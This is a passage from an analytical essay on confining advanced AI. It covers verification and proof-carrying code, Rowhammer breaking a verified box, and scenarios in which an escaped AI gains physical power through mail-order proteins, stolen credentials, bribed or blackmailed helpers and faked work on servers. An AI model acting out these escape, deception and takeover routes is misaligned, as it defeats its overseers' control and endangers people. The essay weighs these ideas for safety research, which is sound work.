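That is only mildly reassuring, because five states is very few. The best six-state machine that Alfonseca and colleagues knew of runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, and an AI is far more complicated than either machine. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but think a machine meant to end epidemics or poverty couldn't work under such restrictions. CSER replies that even a very capable AI could be built not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It also concedes that a complex AI may be unpredictable in practice even if it is predictable in principle, which is the more serious obstacle for a large neural network.

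Keepers can avoid much of this difficulty by refusing to run whatever they can't verify. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the control strategy stops it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A cautious box gives up part of the second requirement:

| Program | Perfect control | Cautious box |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Harmless, and the keepers have a proof | Runs it | Runs it |
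| Harmless, but the keepers have no proof | Runs it | Blocks it |

The theorem rules out perfect control, but it still allows a cautious box that blocks any program it can't confirm is safe. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way, and they reject some programs that would have run without trouble. Alfonseca and colleagues say that even in the best case, people will have to accept a small error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. But all of those errors could be false alarms, which would deprive the keepers of useful programs without hurting anybody. A cautious box might, however, block nearly everything worth running.

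A time limit also makes HaltHarm easier to judge. Without one, *T* might run for a million years before stopping. If the keepers cut off every program after an hour, they need to know only whether *T* stops within that hour, and they can find out by running *T* in isolation for an hour.

Better still, the keepers can prove something about the box instead of the AI. Suppose an output device is designed to display only eight fixed answers, as with the low-bandwidth oracle. A proof that it never displays anything else doesn't depend on what the AI computes or whether it ever stops, so it covers every possible AI.

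The theorem therefore does not support the any-channel claim. It does not address channels or persuasion, and it has little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to an unintelligent program that can run other programs and has a harmful operation available. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a confined AI has such an operation, which is the point the two sides dispute.

### Proof as a barrier

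Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that an AI, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". They want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program would come with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a human-chosen specification, and special hardware would run the program only after checking the proof. Similar hardware would guard dangerous equipment. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would work only when given a proof of safety.

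People would not have to find these proofs or even understand them. An untrusted AI could write both the program and its proof, as long as it didn't write the checker. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time needed to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. One checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines of Python.

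Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems people deploy this way will not be neural networks, because those are too messy to verify easily. Instead, networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs attached. When they proposed this, no AI could write and prove programs on the scale they needed. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that by November 2025, AI succeeded at 82% of such tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. The machine-checked mathematics of 2026 suggests that finding proofs will not be the main obstacle for long, but rewriting everything a large language model can do as readable code is a much bigger job.

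Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

This goes too far in practice. A system could be safe even if the shortest proof of its safety is too long for anyone to write down. A way to break in may also exist but be useless to the AI. For example, nobody can prove that an intruder will never guess a random 128-bit key, because a lucky guess is always possible, but keepers can reasonably rely on the AI not making one. Such cases need proofs that a disaster is extremely improbable, which Tegmark and Omohundro list among the problems still to solve.

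### When the hardware departs from the model

In his quiz show, Yudkowsky imagines a program that provably never writes to a certain area of memory. A machine has verified the proof, which covers all the software on the computer and extends down to an accurate map of the transistors. The sceptical contestant says that a superintelligence in this program couldn't change the forbidden memory without breaking the laws of arithmetic. Yudkowsky answers that it could change the memory without breaking those laws.

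His example is Rowhammer. Ordinary memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells in tightly packed rows. Repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row enough to change a bit there. The theorem is still true, because the program has never written to the forbidden area, but the contents of that area have changed. Security researchers have used such changes to gain privileges the computer was supposed to deny them.

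The proof shows that the program will obey the specification if the hardware behaves according to the model. Rowhammer violates that condition. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the operating-system kernel seL4 as a triumph of human verification, but its proof dates from 2009 and researchers first published Rowhammer in 2014, so the verifiers could hardly have included Rowhammer in their model. The specification can also be incomplete. If it covers only memory, a program that never writes to forbidden memory may still send radio signals, as GSMem did.

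Tegmark and Omohundro know about the gap. They describe an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction then charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. Several of their open problems are about hardware. They also suggest three kinds of answer to Yudkowsky.

Engineers can include more physical effects in their model. Once they know about Rowhammer, they can measure how many times a memory row can be accessed before neighbouring rows change, and require a proof that no program will exceed a tenth of that number. Tegmark and Omohundro want such limits on error for every kind of hardware, from locks to DNA synthesisers, but engineers can't calculate limits for effects that nobody has discovered.

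Redundancy gives some protection against undiscovered effects. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extend the idea from accidental faults to deliberate attacks. Keepers could use three checkers from different manufacturers and run a program only if all three accept its proof. As with human guards, this works only if the checkers don't share a weakness, but chips from different manufacturers often contain the same kind of memory.

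Simpler hardware seems the most promising answer. A checker of a few hundred lines doesn't need the enormous amounts of fast, dense memory that an AI does, so it could run on a slow chip with static memory. Static memory holds each bit in a small circuit instead of as a leaking charge, so it isn't vulnerable to Rowhammer. The AI could submit proofs to that chip but couldn't run its own code there. Its choice of proof would still affect which parts of the memory the checker uses, so the keepers should restrict the length and format of the proofs they accept.

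Yudkowsky's objection establishes that no proof about a computer is unconditional, but not that every verified box can be escaped. An unknown physical effect would help the AI only if the AI could trigger it by computing, work out what it does without being able to study the hardware from outside, and use it to change something that matters. Rowhammer meets all of these conditions in many ordinary computers. Neither side has an estimate of how many more such effects exist in a chip designed to have as few as possible, which is an empirical question.

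### What is easy to specify and what isn't

The same gap appears in a broader form outside the computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a family of approaches with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

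How much this matters depends on what the proof is about. To prove that only three bits leave a box, engineers need a model of a small output device, which they can design to be simple. Proving that a new drug harms nobody would require an accurate model of the human body, which doesn't exist. Tegmark and Omohundro's programme therefore looks weakest where they want biochemical AI to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. They say that people needn't wait for a formal definition of "don't harm humans", because security properties are easier to specify and valuable in themselves. That is a good reason to verify a box, but it doesn't address Alice's case, in which the box may work perfectly while she carries the AI's molecule out of it.

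### Security without certainty

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), a paper from the think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize, but do not prove, that reliable safeguards are feasible, because even a superintelligence must obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Security engineers already build on such limits. They combine primitives, basic building blocks grounded in mathematics or physics, into protocols and specify exactly what attacker the result is meant to withstand.

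In the paper's main scenario, two people exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan's assumed powers grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders move their keys offline, add Faraday shielding, and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length that they never reuse.

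The one-time pad is an example of a limit that intelligence can't overcome. Suppose AIvan intercepts five encrypted letters. Each of the 26⁵, or 11,881,376, possible five-letter messages would produce those letters under exactly one key, and every key is equally likely, so "FIGHT" and "TRUCE" fit equally well. AIvan could list every possible message in an instant and still know no more about which one is right than it did before intercepting the letters.

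But the proof covers only what AIvan can learn from the encrypted letters. AIvan could still steal the key, read the message before encryption, or trick one of the two people. For this reason, Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels. They think persuasion is uncertain and likely to attract attention, and they recommend requiring several people's approval or splitting a secret among them. For example, a key can be split among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, but any two together learn nothing about it.

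The scenario also deals with stopping an AI from reading information, whereas a box must stop it from sending information out. Encryption can protect the codes that control the box, but it can't prevent the AI inside from hiding a message in its answers.

Critics of the paper say that it relies on safeguards humans have already beaten. The malicious program Stuxnet crossed an air gap to sabotage Iranian centrifuges. They add that a Faraday cage doesn't help if somebody opens it, and that an AI may need very little bandwidth. These are fair objections to relying on any one safeguard, though Stuxnet had people outside to plan the attack and get it carried in. A confined AI would need someone to carry its code out, which its keepers could do unwittingly by installing software it wrote.

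Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to make the AI use more time, computing power or energy, and to make people more likely to notice it. They don't claim that perfect defence is possible. Slowing the AI down helps only if somebody is watching it. The critics also answer that repeatedly reassessing and improving defences could take years, which is too slow if AI advances quickly. AISI's experience in 2026 supports the critics, since models went from beating its weakly defended test network to beating its hardened one in only about eight months.

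The critics are more hopeful about requiring many people to agree, but they doubt that this could protect everything an AI might attack, such as water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars. They still think it is worth trying, because defences in the outside world would work against an AI that had escaped or that nobody had tried to confine.

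## From an e-mail to physical power

An AI that escapes may start with only an e-mail account and some rented computing, which it has to turn into control over physical things to become powerful. The best-known account of how it could do this is in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, where Yudkowsky uses it to support his claim about medium-bandwidth channels. In his scenario, the AI e-mails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and someone mixes the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

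### What each step assumes

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The AI reaches the internet | Its keepers connected it, or it has already escaped |
| It designs proteins that assemble themselves into a factory | It can work out how new molecules behave together, with few or no experiments |
| It orders them | It has money and a believable identity, and the firm accepts the order |
| Someone mixes them | This person follows the instructions correctly and reports nothing odd |
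| The factory starts working | The design succeeds within the few attempts available, and the AI can send it instructions |
| The factory builds tougher machines that copy themselves | Such machines are possible, and something made of protein can build them |
| The machines overpower humanity | Nobody notices in time, and the AI no longer needs people to keep its computers running |

The AI in this scenario starts with internet access, so the scenario tests only whether it could use that access to gain power, not whether it could get out of a box.

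The AI needs an unwitting helper, even if it doesn't have to persuade a gatekeeper. In *AGI Ruin*, it bribes or persuades this person. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky had it pay, blackmail or fool them. He imagined the plan taking about a week, which would give an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human the equivalent of more than 19,000 years to think. He admitted that he was guessing and expected a smarter mind to find a better way.

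For this reason he calls the scenario a lower bound. A superintelligence should find a plan at least as good as the best one a human can describe, so refuting one plan doesn't prove that the AI would fail. But the scenario is a lower bound only if its plan would work. If it wouldn't, the claim that a foothold is enough needs a different example.

The AI also has to control what forms in the beaker. A microscopic machine has no room for a superintelligent mind, so its instructions must come from outside. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky suggested sending them as vibrations from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker. One reader calculated that even the highest note people can hear has a wavelength of about 7 centimetres in water, and asked how such a long wave could control something so small. The wave couldn't push one machine without pushing its neighbours, but it could still carry a message,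 because a small detector can pick up a long wave. At 1,000 bits a second, a megabyte of instructions would take a little over two hours. The helper would have to leave a connected computer and a loudspeaker next to the beaker, which would make the job harder to pass off as routine.

### Living cells as an existence proof

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea of such a factory in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main evidence is that nature already has many of them. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and their numbers can double in less than a day. Inside each cell, ribosomes read genetic instructions and build the proteins they describe. Tiny, programmable, self-copying factories are therefore physically possible.

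The contents of a beaker would become powerful by copying themselves. A millionth of a gram of material that doubled every day would weigh about a tonne after 40 days if it never ran short of anything, though in practice it would run short. *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and that a machine made largely of some rare material would be limited in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, have in mind machines that build themselves mostly from air, as trees do.

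They also argue that living things fall far short of what is physically possible, because evolution has trouble making several changes at once if none of them helps alone. Suppose a useful device needs five genes, each of which one animal in ten carries. Only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, so evolution can hardly favour the combination, whereas an engineer can put in all five parts at once. Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale, although people find wheels easy to make.

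To show how much technology might improve on biology, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. They concede that his exact design might not work, but argue that a thousand failed designs don't matter if one succeeds. That is true for engineers who can keep trying after a thousand failures, but an AI working in secret through a hired helper probably couldn't make that many attempts.

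Cells prove that self-replicating molecular machines are possible. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could build such machines from a mail-order kit within weeks, since evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of trials.

AlphaFold is better evidence about speed. When Yudkowsky first described the scenario, critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes proteins fold into without computers the size of planets. AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, then predicted many of those shapes with ordinary computers, and Yudkowsky says he hears the objection less often now. The critics were wrong about the computing power, but AlphaFold still depended on decades of laboratory work, because it learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured. Most of those proteins were natural, so a system that predicts them well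 may do worse on unfamiliar designs. Inventing a set of proteins that assemble into a working factory is also harder than predicting the shape of a single protein.

### What happened when people tried

Yudkowsky calls the final machines "diamondoid bacteria". In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) concluded that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase about two years earlier. The closest real research titotal found was diamond mechanosynthesis, an attempt to build things by pushing atoms into place with a very fine tip.

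The scientists in the Nanofactory Collaboration wanted to build a nanofactory. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes this as a machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple materials such as natural gas into large products with every atom in its planned position. The group started work in the early 2000s. It expected to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

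Nearly all of its members were theorists. In one paper, they simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small can't grip anything by friction, so it has to bond chemically with its load and then break the bond. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall, and ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the atoms tended to come away with the tool. The better of two designs failed four times out of five, and the other failed every time. Tools that touched each other could also fuse. In a later paper, the theorists reported that the better design worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe.

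Nobody managed to test it. The only experimental team, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of its surface. Without a clear image, an experimenter can't tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. Moriarty's team switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could tell, the collaboration ended in the early 2010s without having placed a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

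The theorists had worked carefully, but an obstacle their calculations didn't cover stopped the project. titotal considers such obstacles typical of laboratory work and almost impossible to predict without experience of the particular material. He guesses that, at the present rate of research, nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they ever come. He notes that Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010.

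This history counts against diamond machines, but it covers only one small, poorly funded human project. In a comment under *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal stressed that he was examining one proposed weapon, not claiming to debunk AI risk as a whole. He also thinks machines made of DNA are more promising than diamond ones. That fits the first half of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the factory is made of protein. In the second half, that soft factory must build hard machines, and titotal doubts that a wobbly biological arm would hold a tool more steadily than a computer-controlled tip does.

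### How far thinking can replace experiments

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that titotal had answered the wrong question. Kokotajlo wanted to know what a million superintelligences could achieve in a few years. The two compared their guesses.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a general-purpose, self-copying diamond factory possible at all? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
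| Is some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria possible, in any material? | About 95% | Above 95% |
| Could a million superintelligences build one in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his last number, and thought titotal had done the same. They agree that remarkable machines are possible, but disagree about how many experiments it would take to build one and how quickly an AI could carry them out.

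An AI can't avoid experiments by simulating everything. An exact description of 300 particles that can each be in two states may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations. With the most common one for this kind of work, doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take about eight times as long, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 100 times as many atoms. The approximation is also poor at modeling the weak forces between molecules, which matter a great deal to tiny moving parts. Another critic, who runs a company trying to build such machines, says that this kind of simulation has given very precise predictions that then failed in the laboratory. An AI may have no way to know which omitted effect matters until a test fails.

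Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, including two on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no vehicle could cut it below an hour, because the shopping itself takes that long. Similarly, a very fast thinker could be slowed down by having to wait for experiments.

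But they argue that a clever mind would shorten the remaining hour too. It could find the answer in old data, look for a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once and do the hard work of untangling the results. It could also build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

That last trick is useful when only a few facts are in doubt. A design that depends on ten open yes-or-no questions has to work in 1,024 possible situations, and with thirty questions the number exceeds a billion. Their example of the Human Genome Project also supports both sides. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years. It still took 13 years and many laboratories.

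Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that nanotechnology is "mostly" a cognitive challenge, one that an AI could solve by thinking. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes replacing such guesses with calculations, for example of how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if an army of AIs worked on it at a hundred times human speed. Epoch AI knew of only one public analysis of this general kind, and it was about solar power.

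Some of titotal's pessimism is out of date. In 2023, AI helped him mainly by speeding up his programming a little, whereas the agents of 2026 worked for hours without help and repaired their own tools. They would speed up the calculations far more. His other bottlenecks are physical, such as ordering parts, preparing samples and maintaining equipment. An AI would have to wait for the people it hired to do this work, or first get people to build a fully automated laboratory, which titotal expects to take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thinks it might take less than one, but he assumes a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants", whereas a confined AI might start with only an e-mail account.

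### Keeping the work secret

The ordering step itself is realistic. Researchers commonly design a protein on a computer, work out the matching DNA, and have a company make and post it, as Asimov Press describes.

Many suppliers screen orders for sequences from known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Comparing sequences with a list is a sensible defence against someone who wants a known disease, but the list would not include parts for a machine that nobody has built. Customer checks should hinder this plan more. The AI would need to get a real laboratory to cooperate or create a convincing fake one, and either would involve more people who might ask questions.

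Secrecy also conflicts with speed. Suppose one round of designing, ordering, mixing and reporting takes a week. One helper gives the AI about 50 attempts a year, and 100 helpers give it about 5,000. But if each of the 100 has an independent 1% chance of alerting somebody during the year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. People might not act on the alert, since an odd request from an unknown client is not obviously the start of a catastrophe. Kokotajlo agrees that building such machines would be significantly harder in secret. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping the attempt if they look for it.

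### Earning, stealing and hiring

Yudkowsky and Soares say their case doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and they deliberately left it out of the takeover story in their book. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* goes further and assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI can't improve itself much, and that it is no more persuasive than the most skilled human con artist. The AI still has speed, an excellent memory and a talent for planning. Nintil expects it to begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet. Eventually it would have to find a way to give people orders, and probably to build robots.

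According to Nintil, the danger depends heavily on the AI's surroundings. The same AI could do nothing of interest in the Amazon jungle and not much in seventeenth-century London. It is dangerous now because people can rent computers fairly anonymously and conduct so many of their relationships online. If so, requiring server companies to identify their customers would make a foothold less valuable, however intelligent the AI was.

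Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by numbers alone. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Using a published forecast of these computing requirements, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

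People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would prepare for this by finding human allies who would rent property and servers in their own names, so that the authorities would see nothing unusual. Or the AIs could stay on their owner's servers and fake signs of useful work while doing something else.

Karnofsky's AIs are numerous mostly because companies find it profitable to run huge numbers of them. A single AI that has just escaped has no such population and must pay for every copy itself. Suppose a copy costs $50,000 a year to run and earns $100,000. If the AI spends all its profit on more copies, it doubles its numbers every year and has about 1,000 copies after ten years. If it could double every month, it would reach that number in ten months.

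Which of these is closer to the truth depends heavily on competition. Once companies sell the same skills cheaply, an escaped AI can charge little more than it costs to run, so it will hardly grow. An AI far ahead of everything on the market could charge much more. Karnofsky writes that a world with few AIs may also be more dangerous than one with many, because a single AI could copy itself with little competition for server space.

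Stealing money is quicker than earning it. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money during its break-in, but it did get other people's credentials, which a thief could use. An AI that could interview convincingly by video might also get a job at a company and steal from it.

Spending stolen cryptocurrency may be harder than taking it. Investigators can follow it from account to account, and exchanges can freeze it. Thieves who work for a government have its protection, which an escaped AI would lack unless it made a deal with one.

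### Does paying people count as persuasion?

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people. They think it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Whether getting help this way counts as direct persuasion depends on what the helpers know.

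| Helper | Knows it is an AI? | Why they help | Direct persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freelancer doing routine work | No | Pay | No |
| A laboratory worker who believes a cover story | No | Pay and the story | No, but it is deception |
| An official whom the AI blackmails anonymously | No | Fear | No, but it is coercion |
| A guard who takes a bribe from the AI | Yes | Pay | Yes |
| A supporter who rents servers for the AI | Yes | Sympathy or a promised reward | Yes |

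Bribing the guard counts as direct persuasion because the bribe appeals to the guard's self-interest and the guard knows who is offering it. By the same test, several of the allies Karnofsky describes would be persuaded directly, since the AIs promise to treat them well after taking over. His argument therefore relies on persuasion more than the any-channel claim allows, although hired strangers could replace some of these allies.

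Paying someone works best as a substitute for persuasion when the job looks ordinary, such as forwarding a parcel or filling in a form. The stranger the job, the more convincing an explanation the helper will want. To get someone to mix the contents of unlabelled vials beside a loudspeaker for a client who never appears on camera, the AI would have to lie fairly well. It could split the work into smaller jobs, each ordinary enough to need no explanation, but it would then have to manage more people and rely on them not discussing the work with each other.

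Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI would find willing supporters. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a model that often flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, though it had not been trying to recruit them. This is evidence that people become attached to an AI. But these users were asking a company to restore a product they liked, which is legal and costs nothing. Secretly renting servers for an escaped AI is a much larger favour. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of them would agree, but that might be enough for an AI with hundreds of millions of users.

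The supplement's other comparison is with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They are a good example of people who exercised power through a narrow channel even though the guards never released them. But they had loyal followers before they went to prison, and everyone outside knew what happened to people who disobeyed. A newly escaped AI would have neither advantage, so it would first have to build its organisation by paying wages.

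### How long an AI would still need people

An AI's computers need electricity, repairs and spare parts, and people provide all of these. Some critics of the protein scenario consider this a decisive objection. An AI that started a nuclear war or a plague would destroy the workforce that keeps it running, and it would have to replace everything from mines to chip factories before it could do without people. It would do better to make itself useful and let people build whatever it wanted. While it waited, other developers would produce other AIs, some of which might defend humanity.

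The usual reply is that a hostile AI would accept this advice and cooperate only for as long as it had to. It might offer people blueprints for robots to settle Mars, and check at every stage whether it could manage without people yet. Its dependence gives it a good reason to keep people alive but not much reason to leave them in charge, just as rulers who depend on millions of workers don't always let the workers govern.

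People would still have something to bargain with. In *Import AI 462*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark therefore treats progress towards an AI that can sustain itself as a measure of how much leverage humans are losing.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

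Lee's main reason is that physical things take longer than people expect. Six years before the interview, he wrote about small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots lack good enough hands and break down too often. Once someone has a good one, he thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion of them cheaply. Cotra suspects the main weakness of today's humanoids is their software, in which case better AI could make the existing bodies much more useful.

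A rough calculation shows how far apart these views are. Cotra says that manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Starting from 10,000 this year and doubling annually, they would make 100 million a year after about 13 years and a billion after about 17, which is within Lee's range. To reach 100 million a year within ten years, production would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year. Cotra's forecast therefore requires growth faster than doubling, an AI economy that runs on fewer robots, or a different technology. She considers the last of these possible, since a superintelligence might direct people and robots in laboratories to create small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The protein scenario would then be a way to skip the robots.

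They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all the workers in the world's chip factories vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of people know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, since automating the work is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

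An AI may not need to be fully self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee both imagine an earlier stage at which people wearing cameras and earpieces do whatever physical work the AI tells them to. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He expects such a society to need tens of millions of people, partly because somebody has to be present at every mine and every broken cable.

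Cotra guesses that the number today is also tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to track it as it falls. An AI that needed that many people would need something like a functioning country, but one that needed only a few hundred could rely on people it had coerced or who had chosen its side.
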